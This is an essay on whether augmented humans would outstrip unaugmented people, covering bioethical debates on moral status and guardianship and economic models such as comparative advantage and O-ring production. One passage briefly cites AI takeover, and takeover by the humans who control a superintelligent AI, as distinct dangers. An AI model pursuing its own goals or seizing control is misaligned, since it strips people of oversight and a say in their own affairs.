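# Would Augmented People Leave Unaugmented Humans Behind? The Arguments and Evidence on Being Overtaken by New Intelligence

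## What augmentation is, and three ways of being left behind

Human augmentation is the use of technology to raise a healthy person's abilities above what they would otherwise be. The technology can be inside the body, like a brain implant, or outside it, like a computer program. A person who lacks a given augmentation, by choice or because they can't get it, is unaugmented. Writers on bioethics mostly say "unenhanced" instead.

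Suppose an augmented person and an unaugmented person want the same thing. An augmented lawyer applying for a job could read and remember a thousand pages in an afternoon. An augmented candidate for office could work out, street by street, which argument would persuade which voters. In a court case over a boundary, an augmented neighbour could file forty pages of excellent argument a day until the other runs out of money. The unaugmented person would have the same formal rights as before, but she might not get the job, the office or the hearing. If the gap grew large enough, the augmented person might ignore her altogether.

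Some philosophers would not count every such advantage as an enhancement. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, reserve that word for interventions that change how a person functions, either beyond the normal range or by adding a capacity that normal people lack. A calculator is not an enhancement in this sense, because it does the multiplication without making its owner better at arithmetic. Erler and Müller use "intellectual augmentation" for the wider class that includes such tools. The lawyer who loses the post has little reason to care whether her rival's ability comes from his brain or from a tool. The difference does affect how long a gap lasts, because an employer can distribute a program in a day, but nobody can give an adult a different genome.

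### The routes to augmentation

The oldest form of augmentation is drugs, such as stimulants and the so-called nootropics that people take for focus or memory. Many are on sale, but researchers dispute how much they help healthy people. Brain stimulation usually passes a weak electric current through the scalp. Erler and Müller report that it has a good safety record in both healthy people and patients, but that questions remain about long-term use.

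A brain-computer interface links the brain to a computer by reading signals from the brain or writing signals to it. Some are headsets, such as a BrainCo headband that a few Chinese schools have tried. It gives teachers a reading of each pupil's attention, although critics doubt that such headsets measure attention reliably. Others need surgery, and their makers aim them mainly at patients. In November 2026 Elon Musk's Neuralink announced that the US drug regulator had cleared it to begin a pivotal trial, the late stage of testing that can support an application to sell a device. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the company had by then worked with more than 30 participants and that the implant remains investigational. The implant is meant to let paralysed people control digital devices, which is a long way from making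 healthy people cleverer.

In embryo selection, parents undergoing fertility treatment choose among several embryos whose DNA a clinic has read. The clinic gives each embryo a polygenic score, which predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. *HIA and X-risk part 2*, an essay on raising human intelligence, notes that companies already sell this to lower disease risk. Embryo editing, which would change the variants directly, is much less advanced. Millidge (2025), in *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment*, lists reliability and making many edits at once as unsolved problems. The most ambitious schemes also need unlimited lab-grown eggs and sperm, which biologists have produced in mice but not yet in humans. Millidge guesses that it will be 15 to 30 years before anyone could deploy all of these techniques widely. The children would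 then need at least another twenty years to grow up.

AI tools have come furthest. *AI as IA* lists voice assistants, programs that help doctors reach a diagnosis, and automated financial advisers, each good at one narrow task. Since then, general assistants that write, program and do research have come into everyday use. Emulated minds are the least developed. Each would be a copy of a particular person's brain, scanned in detail and run on a computer, and nobody has come close to making one.

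These routes differ in speed as well as in power. Developers can release a new AI model within days, while a child born from an embryo chosen this year will not take an entrance exam until the 2040s. So if a large gap between people opens in the next two decades, unequal access to AI tools is a more likely cause than genes.

### What an IQ figure means

People who argue about genetic routes tend to state the size of the gap in IQ points. Large increases in human cognitive ability are usually called human intelligence amplification (HIA), and *HIA and X-risk part 2* suggests picturing a gain of 30 or 50 points, enough to take someone from average to genius or from genius to world-class genius. *Intelligence quotient scores among early-treated phenylketonuria patients*, a medical review, explains that the widely used Wechsler scale has an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so 68%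 of people score between 85 and 115. If scores follow a normal curve, a gain of 30 points would lift an average person above roughly 98% of the population, and a gain of 50 would put them at a level that about one person in 2,300 reaches.

The tests used to calculate the score include vocabulary, working memory, spatial puzzles, analogies and processing speed. People who do well on one kind of task tend to do well on the others. Psychologists call the general factor behind this pattern *g*, and the full-scale score estimates it (*Genes, Cells and Brain Areas of Intelligence* gives a short account). *Critical Thinking* reports that scores correlate with school results, job prestige and income, though the article is otherwise critical of relying on them.

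A correlation is weaker than an explanation, though. *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* points out that physiologists can explain why the height of a column of mercury tracks blood pressure, but nobody has a comparable theory of how differences in the way minds work produce differences in test scores. The tests also miss a good deal. A *Book Review* of *The Rationality Quotient* lists creativity, interpersonal skill, morality and empathy among the things critics find missing, and adds rational thinking, which one might have expected an intelligence test to measure. Morality and empathy are the serious omissions for the question of being left behind, because even a 50-point gain in someone's score would not indicate how they meant to treat other people.

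The IQ scale also stops working at the top. Millidge mentions proposals for people with IQs "up into the 300s". An IQ score essentially ranks a person against others who took the test, and a score of 300 is more than 13 standard deviations above the mean, where there is nobody to compare them with. Such a score can therefore only mean "far beyond anyone alive".

### Three kinds of loss

"Left behind" can mean three things, and a claim about one of them is often no evidence for the others.

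A person's relative position is her rank in income, skill or prestige. Her living standard is the food, housing, health and free time she has, regardless of what others have. Power and standing cover her share in decisions, her legal protection, and her moral status, which is how much her interests and rights must count for others.

Suppose a hypothetical unaugmented lawyer earns 60,000 a year today, the same as her colleagues. Twenty years later, she earns 90,000 after adjusting for inflation, while augmented lawyers earn 900,000. New medicines have also cured her arthritis, so her living standard has risen by any ordinary measure. But her relative position has fallen. She earns a tenth of what augmented lawyers earn, and an augmented bidder always outbids her for the house beside the good school. That house is a positional good, meaning its value to its owner depends on how many others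 have it, or have more of it. Economic growth cannot give everyone the best address. She has also lost her influence in the bar association. She can still vote there, but it no longer asks unaugmented members about its rules because their comments never contain anything new.

Being left behind in one of these ways can also lead to another. If rich bidders drive up the price of all housing, not just on the best street, her fall in rank starts to lower her living standard. Loss of power is probably the most dangerous of the three over a long period, because someone without a say keeps her comforts only as long as others keep providing them.

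Two works from around the turn of the century set out contrasting versions of the worry. In his book *Remaking Eden* (1997), the Princeton biologist Lee Silver imagined the United States in 2350. An extract, *It's not the meek who will inherit* (Silver, 1998), divides the population into the "GenRich", the 10% who carry synthetic genes, and the "Naturals", who do not. The GenRich control the economy, the media and the knowledge industry. Naturals do low-paid service work or labouring, and their state schools teach only the basics. Marriages between the two groups are mostly infertile, and biologists in the story expect two separate species by the end of the millennium. Silver thought parents would bring this about and governments could not stop them, because a clinic needs only common laboratory equipment and could run as a small business.

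If clinics are as cheap to run as Silver argues, it is hard to see why nine people in ten would go without genetic enhancement for three centuries. Beliefnet's *the dawn of a second human species* (2000), a reply at the time, also doubted that the technology would stay expensive. Silver's stronger argument is that gains accumulate. Each generation of GenRich children starts from where its parents' genes left off, so latecomers have more catching up to do even after prices fall. Even so, this might not produce two separate classes. A commenter on *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future*, an online essay answering Millidge, expects a broad continuum of ability because parents would want different things for their children, older and weaker methods would spread while newer ones appeared, and genes only partly determine how people turn out.

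Chiang (2000) imagined a gentler outcome in "The Evolution of Human Science", a story first published in *Nature* as an editorial from the future. Gene therapy before birth has produced "metahumans", who share their findings directly from brain to brain. Ordinary scientists cannot follow this work. They have given up original research and spend their careers deciphering translated metahuman papers and taking metahuman devices apart to see how they work. Few parents still choose the therapy, because a metahuman child grows up incomprehensible to them. Unlike Silver's Naturals, who lose both rank and power and whose schools get worse, Chiang's humans live in abundance and face no danger of extinction, but they no longer make discoveries of their own.

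### Two gaps, and dependence on restraint

Silver and Chiang both wrote about a gap between augmented and unaugmented people. Most recent alarm is about the gap between all humans, augmented or not, and new non-human minds such as AI systems. Writers often confuse the two, understandably, because the same AI system can contribute to both. It widens the gap between the person directing it and other people, but if it began to pursue its own goals, it would be a rival to everyone. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research group Forethought, lists takeover by AI and takeover by the humans who control a superintelligent AI as separate dangers. The second would be an extreme case of power concentration, in which a small group gains lasting control over decisions that used to need many people's cooperation.

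As Erler and Müller summarise it, Musk's case for brain implants is that AI will make humans obsolete unless they merge with it. Even if the merger worked, anyone without an implant would be behind both AI and the people who had merged with it.

In each of these gaps, the weaker party depends on the stronger party's restraint. Millidge makes this point against those who find augmented humans reassuring. He imagines society spending about a trillion dollars a year, as it now does on data centres, to enhance children at roughly $100,000 each. That would produce ten million highly enhanced people a year, about as many as are born in China today. The arithmetic is crude, but at anything like that scale the enhanced would soon do most of the thinking and valuable work, and everyone else would depend on their decisions. The result could be extinction or gradual disempowerment, in which ordinary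 people lose influence in small steps as institutions stop needing their work and consent.

Restraint can come from law, habit or a need for the other party's labour, as well as from kindness. The New Atlantis' *The Case for Enhancing People* argues that existing legal and political institutions would let enhanced and unenhanced people live together in peace, and that fears of a divide are largely illusory. *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future* gives reasons why such protections might hold better among humans than between humans and machines. Augmented people would still need breathable air and farmland, and a law that stopped swindlers from cheating the parents of a genetically selected genius would also protect the Amish. All of this makes restraint more likely but doesn't guarantee it, and the latter essay allows for a future in which the augmented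 found their own state under a dome and pollute everything outside until it is uninhabitable.

People informally call an outcome like that being steamrolled, which means being overridden by more capable minds that pursue their own ends and need not be hostile. The builders of the dome want clean air for themselves and cheap production, and they do not consider the people outside. Chiang's metahumans disregard humans in the same way, but harmlessly. No discovery would matter more to humans than a treatment that raised ordinary adults' minds to the metahuman level, yet the story's narrator suspects that no metahuman has ever thought to look for one.

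## Philosophical arguments about the rights and standing of unenhanced people

Philosophers and lawyers have debated since the early 2000s whether enhanced people would keep respecting the rights of the unenhanced, and whether they would be justified in stopping. The arguments concern power and standing much more than income. Some writers predict that enhanced people would treat the unenhanced badly. Others conclude that the unenhanced might lose rights even if enhanced people behaved impeccably.

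### The fear of violence

Five years after the announcement of Dolly, the cloned sheep, three health lawyers drafted a treaty to protect the human species. Annas, Andrews and Isasi (2002), in *Protecting the Endangered Human*, wanted every state to make it a crime to begin a pregnancy with a cloned embryo, or with one that carries a deliberate, inheritable genetic change. One of their arguments bears directly on unenhanced people:

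1. If parents succeed in having "better" children through genetic modification, a new human species or subspecies will emerge.
2. Its members will probably see ordinary humans as inferior, and as fit for slavery or slaughter.
3. Ordinary humans may foresee this and kill the newcomers first.
4. Inheritable modification therefore carries a predictable risk of genocide, and the world should outlaw it before anyone succeeds.

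Even if both groups preferred peace, one could still launch a pre-emptive strike because it feared that waiting would leave it defenceless.

Bostrom (2005), in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*, doubts that enhanced people would form a separate species or be hostile to unenhanced people. He expects a continuum of people with different modifications, overlapping with people who have none. He also points out that people in modern societies already differ greatly in strength and intelligence, yet laws still stop them from enslaving one another. The tallest 90% of the population don't band together to kill the shortest 10%, though in principle they could.

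Bostrom's example of height suits his argument because tall people have short children and short friends, and they do not own most of the land. A group whose members attend the same schools, marry each other and fear everyone else is more dangerous. History contains many such groups, and some enslaved people they thought inferior. The example still shows that having the power to destroy a group is not enough to make people use it. Whether enhanced people would behave like the tall or like slave-owners probably depends on whether enhancement spreads through most families or stays within a closed class. Bostrom treats separately the case of a being that could take over the planet, alone or with a few others like it. Anyone who meant to create one would first have to make sure that it had humane inclinations, since ordinary courts could hardly restrain it.

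Annas and colleagues also make an argument that doesn't depend on predicting violence. They argue that altering the species affects everybody, so only a body that represents everyone may approve it, and they see the United Nations as the only candidate. Until such a body approves, the burden of proof should fall on those who want to go ahead. This argument is harder to answer than the one about violence, but many inventions have changed everyone's life without a global vote, and a defender of the treaty has to explain why genes are different. The treaty would also not cover most routes to augmentation, because drugs, implants and AI tools do not alter people's descendants.

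### Equal rights and natural equality

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama worried more about the foundations of law than about war. In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), he argues that equal political rights rest on an empirical fact: people vary a great deal, but they share a humanity that lets any of them communicate with any other and enter into a moral relationship. He quotes Thomas Jefferson's remark that most people are not born with saddles on their backs, nor a favoured few with boots and spurs to ride them. Biotechnology might let us breed some people with saddles and others with spurs, and equal rights would then lose their factual basis. Fukuyama wants states to build institutions, international ones if necessary, that can tell good uses of biotechnology from bad, rather than ban all of it.

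Reason, a libertarian magazine, replied that political equality never rested on biology. Tyranny and slavery were common when all humans were "naturals", and liberal law already applies to the brilliant and the stupid alike. The history is correct, but it shows only that natural equality does not guarantee political equality. Fukuyama's argument depends on a different claim, that political equality cannot survive without natural equality. Nobody has been able to test that claim, because no society has yet contained people who differ by nature as much as he imagines.

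Bostrom replies that Fukuyama treats moral recognition as a fixed quantity, so that giving some to posthumans must take it from somebody else. Western societies extended full status to men without property, to women and to non-white people, and those who already had it kept it. This is encouraging, but in each of those cases the people in power admitted others whom they had wrongly thought inferior. Enhanced people really would be more able, and they would be deciding whether unenhanced people keep the status they already have.

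Some supporters of enhancement use the appeal to nature in its favor. *Human Enhancement, Bioethics, and Moral Diversity* (Cherry and Fan, 2026) reports their argument that natural talent is already unequal, and that enhancement may be a duty because it could reduce this inequality. It would do so only if the least talented got enhancement first or got more of it, and a market in enhancement gives no reason to expect either.

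### Whether anyone could outrank a person

If enhanced people counted for more morally than unenhanced people, equal rights would be mistaken in principle. The philosopher Allen Buchanan tried to rule this out in *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009). He prefers the view, which goes back to Kant, that a person is anyone who can act on reasons, answer to others and hold them to account.

Buchanan argues that anyone who has the capacities that make someone a person has full moral status, however well they can use them. People already differ in how well they reason, and we do not give better reasoners a higher status. Enhancement would give some people more of the same capacities, so they would be enhanced persons with the same status as everyone else. Unenhanced people would still have the capacities that made them persons, so they would keep their status. Buchanan admits that a higher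 status could be coherent even if we cannot imagine it, but he finds the idea unconvincing until somebody describes what would qualify a being for it.

Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, replies that Buchanan wrongly assumes a strong threshold, above which no improvement affects moral status. Agar argues for a weak threshold, above which moderate improvements make no difference but very large ones might. A language school uses weak thresholds when it sorts students into introductory, intermediate and advanced Spanish, since two students can differ a good deal and both belong in the intermediate class. Similarly, all existing persons might have equal moral status even if there is a higher status that nobody has yet reached.

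That makes a higher status possible. To show that it is likely, Agar argues by induction:

1. We already recognise three ranks: rocks, with a moral status of zero; sentient animals such as sheep; and persons.
2. Practical reasoning has no upper limit. In this it resembles mathematics more than knowledge of English, which a speaker could in principle perfect.
3. Since three ranks fall within the range of mental powers we have met, the unlimited range above us probably contains at least one more.
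4. There could therefore be "post-persons", whose moral status is higher than that of "mere persons".

Agar thinks we should not expect to have the description Buchanan demands. Someone who really understands Gödel's incompleteness theorem can reproduce the main steps of its proof. Similarly, Agar argues, anyone who really understood the reasoning that makes someone a post-person could do some of it, and so would already be a post-person. He thinks the rest of us should defer to sincere and abler minds, as weak students of mathematics defer to strong ones.

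Agar argues that post-persons might be entitled to experiment on mere persons, who would make ideal subjects because the two are closely related. Most people accept that it can be right to kill a few innocent people in a supreme emergency, for example to stop a nuclear reactor from destroying a town. They do not accept killing a person to gain a benefit such as a new medicine, though they do accept lethal experiments on monkeys for that purpose. Agar calls the chance of such a gain a supreme opportunity, and asks why persons are exempt. If they are exempt because they can reason, they would still be exempt once post-persons existed. If they are exempt because nobody has a higher moral status, the arrival of post-persons would end the exemption. He prefers the second explanation because beings of each known status may use those below them, as when we feed carrots to rabbits and test treatments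 on rhesus monkeys.

Agar also does not expect post-persons to compensate mere persons for harm. Monkeys have suffered for research on Parkinson's disease, but a doctor who compensated them by putting a monkey ahead of a human patient on the waiting list for treatment would face furious objections. All this assumes that post-persons treat everyone exactly as they deserve, so mere persons could complain only about whoever created the post-persons. Since nobody has a duty to create post-persons, Agar concludes that we should not take the risk.

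#### The weakness of the induction

Agar's case rests on only three observations, and the first barely counts, because a rock is treated the same whether it has zero moral status or none at all. Agar regards his case as stronger than the argument for life elsewhere in the universe, which reasons from one inhabited planet. But planets are separate instances of one kind of thing, whereas moral ranks are categories philosophers drew up. Each higher rank also began with a new kind of capacity, first feeling and then reasoning about what to do, and much more reasoning ability is not obviously a new kind.

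The step from higher rank to permissible sacrifice is even weaker. A person, unlike a sheep, can ask for a justification, weigh it and refuse, however clever the other party is. If this ability is why nobody may use persons as material, persons would keep that protection after post-persons arrived. Agar's evidence also depends on the assumption that people may use animals much as they now do. McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, thinks that the extra pleasure of a meal with meat is too trivial to justify the suffering and slaughter of billions of animals a year. If he is right, much of the treatment of animals from which Agar infers what post-persons may do to persons is itself wrong.

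McMahan nevertheless gives the idea of a higher rank better support than Agar does. He imagines "supra-persons", whose mental capacities exceed ours by more than ours exceed those of the highest animals. He suspects that Buchanan is right about mere increases in existing capacities. But self-consciousness and the ability to act on reasons seem to have emerged when several animal capacities improved together, and further improvement might produce something equally new. He suggests that supra-persons might have the robust kind of free will that many people wrongly believe they have. Or they might literally experience other people's mental states while reflecting on them from their own point of view, which would be a better basis for moral action than empathy. Both examples partly meet Buchanan's demand for a description and count against Agar's claim that mere persons could not give one.

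The loss of standing need not be large, though. McMahan imagines that we all agree that killing one innocent person is permissible only if it saves about a thousand others from wrongful killing. It might then be permissible to kill one ordinary person to save 950 or 900 supra-persons, while killing one supra-person might require saving 1,100 or even 2,000 ordinary people. On those figures, an ordinary person would be almost as safe as before and would notice the difference only in a catastrophe. The philosopher Thomas Douglas suggested to Agar that a small difference in status might matter only in emergencies. Agar answers that ranks cover wide ranges, so the gaps between them tend to be large, as they are between levels of Spanish class, but that analogy is weak evidence for a claim about who may experiment on whom.

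In his reply, *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed* (2012), Douglas is sympathetic to the possibility of post-persons but denies that creating them must be wrong. *Is Agar biased against 'post-persons'?* (2013) also grants the possibility and objects that Agar's reasoning favours mere persons. Neither objection offers much comfort to unenhanced people, who would still bear their losses even if the gains to post-persons outweighed them.

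#### What cognitive disability has to do with it

McMahan questions whether mental capacity determines moral status by considering people with the most severe cognitive disabilities, whose capacities are no higher than those of some animals. Most people think it permissible to kill a chimpanzee if its organs would save a human life, but nobody suggests doing this to a disabled human being, even one with lower mental capacities than the chimpanzee. These beliefs conflict if capacity determines status, and if it does not, something else must explain why animals count for less. Many people who think that embryos are human also think that researchers may use them, so membership of the human species does not seem to be the explanation. Supra-persons might also belong to a new species, and if species determined status, their rights would depend on how biologists classified them.

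The rights of unenhanced people are connected to those of disabled people. Someone who holds that disabled people have full status, whatever their abilities, can say the same of an unenhanced person living among supra-persons. Someone who ranks beings by capacity must explain why no rank is higher than their own. McMahan calls that limit "too congenial to be true", though he concedes that his speculations prove nothing. Buchanan's threshold is at least principled, since people either take part in accountability or do not. Its weakness is how it treats those who fall below it, and most defenders of equality would not want to rely on it.

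### How equals could still lose their liberty

A ten-year-old has as strong a right to life as anyone, and still may not sign a mortgage. Rights to run one's own affairs depend on competence as well as on moral status, and the philosopher Daniel Wikler argued in 2009 that enhancement could take them away from ordinary adults. His chapter appeared in the collection *Human Enhancement*. The economist Robin Hanson, who also contributed to the book, quotes it at length in a blog post, *Future Incompetence*. The argument goes step by step:

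1. A humane society may restrict the liberties of adults who cannot manage their own affairs, in order to protect them from serious or irreversible harm.
2. Whether people can manage depends on their surroundings as well as their minds. Someone with a mild intellectual disability may get by on certain farms and be in danger in a city.
3. The majority arranges those surroundings to suit itself, and the less able have no right that rules out every arrangement that is hard for them.
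4. If most people became much cleverer, they would arrange society to suit their new abilities, and people of today's normal intelligence would no longer cope.
5. The enhanced would then be within their rights to restrict the liberties of the unenhanced, for the same humane reasons.

Suppose an augmented majority replaces fixed mortgages with contracts whose terms change every hour. Augmented borrowers follow the changes easily, but an unaugmented borrower can't and loses her house within a month. A well-meaning judge appoints a guardian to manage her money, and later one to make her medical decisions, because treatment choices have become just as hard to follow. Buchanan's threshold of moral status does not help her, because nobody has denied that she is a person.

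Hanson uses the argument to test paternalists, asking whether those who think a superior mind may run other people's lives would let enhanced people run theirs. Most would probably refuse, but rejecting all guardianship would leave people with advanced dementia unprotected from anyone who wanted their savings.

Gentzel (2023), in *Protecting civil liberties in a cognitively enhanced future*, offers a less drastic reply. He argues from classical liberalism, which gives priority to individual liberty, that competent people may restrict the liberties of incompetent people, but that this gives the enhanced no such authority over "normals". His argument requires a standard of competence that does not rise as the majority becomes more intelligent. Such a standard may exist for some decisions, such as choosing a spouse or a religion, because these require a person to know her own mind, and other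 people's intelligence hardly changes that. But managing a pension requires her to understand the financial system, which others can make more complicated. An unenhanced person would therefore probably lose control of her money long before she lost the right to marry.

The argument also assumes that the majority has more freedom to complicate life than it does. Wikler denies that the less able could forbid every environment that disadvantages them, but they might still have a weaker claim to a simple option wherever one is cheap to provide. Many countries require ramps beside public stairs on similar grounds. People who found everything easy could write a plain version of each mortgage with little effort, so they would have a poor excuse for appointing guardians instead. A program that explained every contract would also work, although it would augment the borrower in that one respect.

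People can also be excluded without any court ruling. In his work on disability and genetics, Buchanan observed that every society has a main form of cooperation, and that its demands determine who can take part. A person who cannot read can participate fully where people farm by hand and seal bargains with a handshake, but the same person is disabled where every job and contract depends on writing. Douglas (2015), in *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View*, considers how this might happen in politics. We think we are entitled to run democratic institutions that some cognitively disabled adults cannot understand and that children may not join. "Superenhanced" beings, capable of much more sophisticated coordination, might claim the same right to replace our institutions with theirs.

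For an ordinary citizen this could be worse than guardianship, because a guardian at least has a duty to look after her. If the system becomes too complex for her, she keeps her vote and her right to speak but cannot follow the negotiations that produce the decisions affecting her. A fair society would have to weigh the interest in simpler rules of people who would otherwise be shut out against abler people's interest in rules that let them use their abilities. Buchanan's point does not imply that the abler side always wins, but there is a danger that abler people would do the weighing.

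Both arguments depend on who designs the institutions of ordinary life. Wikler imagines an enhanced majority. A small enhanced minority could be outvoted, but if it controlled the economy and the media, as Silver's GenRich do, it could make life more complicated for everyone without winning an election.

### Enhanced people overtaken in their turn

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in "Yesterday's Child" (2019) that enhanced people would face a version of this problem themselves. Gene editing cannot yet enhance anyone safely, so a debate about enhancing children makes sense only if the technology improves fast. But if it does, the enhancements given to children in one year will soon be out of date, and every enhanced child will eventually be surpassed by children born later with better ones.

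A hypothetical example shows how quickly this might happen. Suppose the best available gain rises by one IQ point a year, and a girl born in 2050 receives 10 points. At thirty she competes with twenty-year-olds with gains of 20 points. At fifty she works beside twenty-year-olds with gains of 40, and is as far behind them as an average person is behind the top 2% today. Sparrow is concerned with who would get jobs under these conditions and with how people would understand themselves and each other. Parents who chose the best available child would know that a better one was coming, and their child would know it too.

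One answer is that obsolescence is mostly a loss of relative position. The woman born in 2050 is still cleverer than she would have been without enhancement, and a rival's greater intelligence makes her worse only at competing for positional goods. This answer holds only while she can take part in society's main form of cooperation. If the twenty-year-olds redesign it for themselves, she is in the same position as Wikler's borrower.

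The first step of the argument also shows only that technology must improve quickly until enhancement is worth having. Progress could slow after that, and if the gains levelled off, a few generations would suffer from obsolescence and later ones would be roughly equal. The argument applies best to changes that people can receive only as embryos, because a fifty-year-old can replace an outdated AI tool if she can pay for the new one.

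Family ties might also reduce the harm. An older generation's own children overtake it, and they have more reason than a separate caste would to keep their parents' pensions simple. Chiang's story suggests a limit to this, since its metahuman children grow up to be incomprehensible to the parents who chose to enhance them.

If Sparrow is right that each generation of enhanced people will be surpassed by the next, enhanced people would have a selfish reason for restraint. An enhanced legislator who, at forty, let the ablest people decide who counts as competent could expect to lose control of her own affairs by seventy. She would do better to vote for a fixed standard of competence, which would also benefit unenhanced people. But she would no longer have this reason if adults could upgrade themselves, or if progress stopped while her group was well ahead.

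## Economic models of what happens to less capable people

Enhanced people could respect everyone's rights, leave every competent adult in charge of her own affairs, and still be ruinous to compete with, because a right to work does not oblige anyone to pay well for it. Economists have several models of what happens to a worker when far more capable people or machines enter the market. They developed most of these models with poor countries or computers in mind, but much of the arithmetic applies to augmented people too. In nearly all the models, an unaugmented person falls in relative position. The models differ on what happens to her living standard, and much of the difference depends on who owns land and other things that nobody can make more of.

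### Positional goods and the benefits of intelligence

An applicant who comes 80th in the entrance exam for a medical school with 100 places will get in. But if 50 of the applicants below her take a drug that lifts them above her, she drops to 130th and loses her place, although she answered as many questions correctly as before. Exam rank is purely positional, because nobody can rise unless somebody else falls. Height is nearly as positional. Bostrom (2003) notes in *Human Genetic Enhancements* that taller men in Western societies earn more and have more influence, but if everybody grew two inches, nobody would be better off. Health is not positional, because a person loses nothing when her neighbour becomes healthier. She may even gain, since the neighbour is less likely to infect her.

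Intelligence is only partly a positional good. Bostrom points out that most of us would like to be a bit cleverer even if it did nothing for our standing. A cleverer person may get a high-status post that would otherwise have gone to a competitor, but other people enjoy her conversation and benefit from the extra tax she pays. An applicant who loses a medical school place to an abler candidate might one day have her life saved by that candidate, now a surgeon. She would have lost relative position but gained in living standard, and the gain may not make up for the loss.

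Anomaly and Jones (2020) argue in *Cognitive Enhancement and Network Effects* that these spillovers are large. On their account, intelligent neighbours vote with better information, give local banks more to lend by saving more, and let a country run more complicated industries. They also cite four experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do well over time only if both resist cheating. Pairs with a higher average IQ cooperated more in all four, and the effect was statistically significant in three.

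Much of the rest of their evidence compares whole countries. Countries with high test scores also tend to be rich and well schooled, and even with statistical controls it is hard to tell what causes what. The most recent of the four experiments paired high scorers with each other and low scorers with each other, so it shows how well able people do together but not whether the people they leave out benefit.

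Competition for positional goods can also make everybody worse off. Bognar (2012), in *Enhancement and Equality*, imagines two couples deciding whether to pay for a treatment that makes a child taller. If neither couple pays, he gives each a score of 1. If only one pays, that couple scores 2 and the other scores −1. If both pay, each scores 0, because neither child gains a height advantage over the other and both couples have spent the money. Each couple does better by paying, whatever the other does, so both pay and end up worse off than if the treatment had never existed. Poor parents suffer most, because they had more urgent uses for the money. Sparrow, in *Enhancement and obsolescence*, accepts that his own objection, about later generations overtaking earlier ones, depends on how far a particular enhancement supplies positional rather than absolute goods.

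Bognar's second model covers enhancements with wider social harms, such as a loss of solidarity. If two people both refrain from enhancing, each gets 1/2. If only one enhances, that person gets 1 and the other gets 0. If both enhance, each gets (1 − *c*)/2, where *c* measures the social harm. When *c* is above 1, a person gains by enhancing only if the other refrains. In a large population that pairs off at random, the share of people who enhance settles at 1/*c*. That is half the population when *c* is 2 and a tenth when *c* is 10, as in Silver's story of the GenRich. Bognar expects the rich to be the ones who enhance, since they can best shield themselves from the harm.

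The random version of the game does not produce a privileged elite. People switch between enhancing and not enhancing until both choices have the same average payoff. At *c* = 2, both groups average 1/4, half of what everyone would have had without the technology. An elite appears only if wealth or custom decides in advance who will enhance and who will give way. That is plausible, but Bognar has to add it to the game as an assumption about power.

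### Trading with someone who is better at everything

People who are worse at every task can still find work, for a reason that the economist David Ricardo explained two centuries ago. Suppose an augmented man can make 100 designs or cook 50 meals in a day, and an unaugmented woman can make 2 designs or cook 10 meals. He is better at both, but he gives up two designs for each meal he cooks, while she gives up only a fifth of a design. Economists say that she has a comparative advantage in meals. Both gain if he gives her between 0.2 and 2 designs for each meal she cooks him.

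Suppose one meal trades for one design and each of them wants five meals a day. Without trade, she spends half the day cooking and has five meals and one design, while he has five meals and 90 designs. If she cooks all day and sells him five meals, she has five designs and he has 95. He still has nineteen times as many designs as she does, but her living standard has risen a great deal, and the trade was in his own interest because it gained him five designs.

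Then somebody builds machines that supply any number of meals at 0.1 design each. Her ten meals now earn one design, less than the two she could make alone, so she stops selling them. She does best by designing all day and buying machine-made meals.

| Her situation | Her day's work | Meals eaten | Designs left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trade | Half cooking, half designing | 5 | 1 |
| Trade at 1 design per meal | Cooking | 5 | 5 |
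| Machines sell meals at 0.1 design | Designing | 5 | 1.5 |

She is still better off than she would be without trade, as Ricardo's principle predicts. But she has 3.5 fewer designs a day than she had before the machines. The principle doesn't rule out this loss, because it only compares trading with working alone and doesn't cover how wages change over time.

Even the standard of living she could reach alone depends on things she may not own. To make two designs a day, she needs a room, a desk and electricity. Suppose a machine could make 50 a day with the same room and electricity. Its owner could offer the landlord ten designs a day in rent, while she could offer at most two. If she is a tenant, she loses the room and can no longer work alone. An equally skilled designer who owned her room could let it for ten designs a day and live better than she had by working.

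A commenter on *AGI will not make labor worthless*, an online essay that relies on comparative advantage, writes that "Comparative advantage alone doesn’t mean you get to eat" and adds that around 20% of people in Africa are undernourished today, even though the world already trades. *On comparative advantage and AGI* compares people with horses, which we still keep for entertainment, though in far smaller numbers than before the car. But horses had no property or political influence, so the comparison fits people who lack both much better than it fits a pensioner with a house.

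### When one mistake ruins the product

A cook and a designer can each work without the other, but many products need a whole team to get everything right. The space shuttle *Challenger* exploded because one kind of component, a seal called an O-ring, failed in the cold. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, modelled production of this kind. In the simplest version, a product needs *n* tasks, one worker does each, and a worker's quality *q* is the probability that she makes no ruinous mistake. The chance that the product comes out right is all the qualities multiplied together:

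*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ

If a product requires ten tasks and each is done at a quality of 0.95, the product succeeds about 60% of the time. At a quality of 0.99, it succeeds about 90% of the time. Kremer assumes that adding workers cannot make up for lower quality, so two mediocre chefs cannot replace one good one.

This arithmetic gives the most able workers a reason to team up with each other. Suppose a team of nine workers of quality 0.99 needs a tenth. Hiring someone of quality 0.99 instead of 0.95 raises its success rate by 3.7 percentage points, while the same choice adds only 2.5 points for a team of nine workers at 0.95. The strong team can therefore outbid the weak one for every strong worker, and workers end up beside others of their own level even if nobody wants to exclude the rest. As a result, wages rise steeply with quality. If we ignore capital, they are proportional to *q*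 to the power *n*, so a worker of 4% higher quality earns 51% more. Able teams also use more machinery, because they are less likely to waste it. If a third of income goes to capital, the pay gap grows to about 86%.

Kremer finds the pattern in ordinary labour markets. For example, secretaries at investment banks earn more than secretaries at retail banks, which makes sense if the best secretaries work with the best bankers. He concedes that each of these facts could have other causes.

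Kremer also shows that abler workers take on products with more tasks, which magnifies small differences in quality. On a ten-task product, a team at 0.99 succeeds 90% of the time, and a flawless augmented team, at the maximum quality of 1, always succeeds. With a hundred tasks, the team at 0.99 succeeds only 37% of the time, while a team at 0.999 succeeds 90% of the time. An excellent unaugmented engineer could therefore lose her place because the work had become more complicated, even if she was as good at her job as before.

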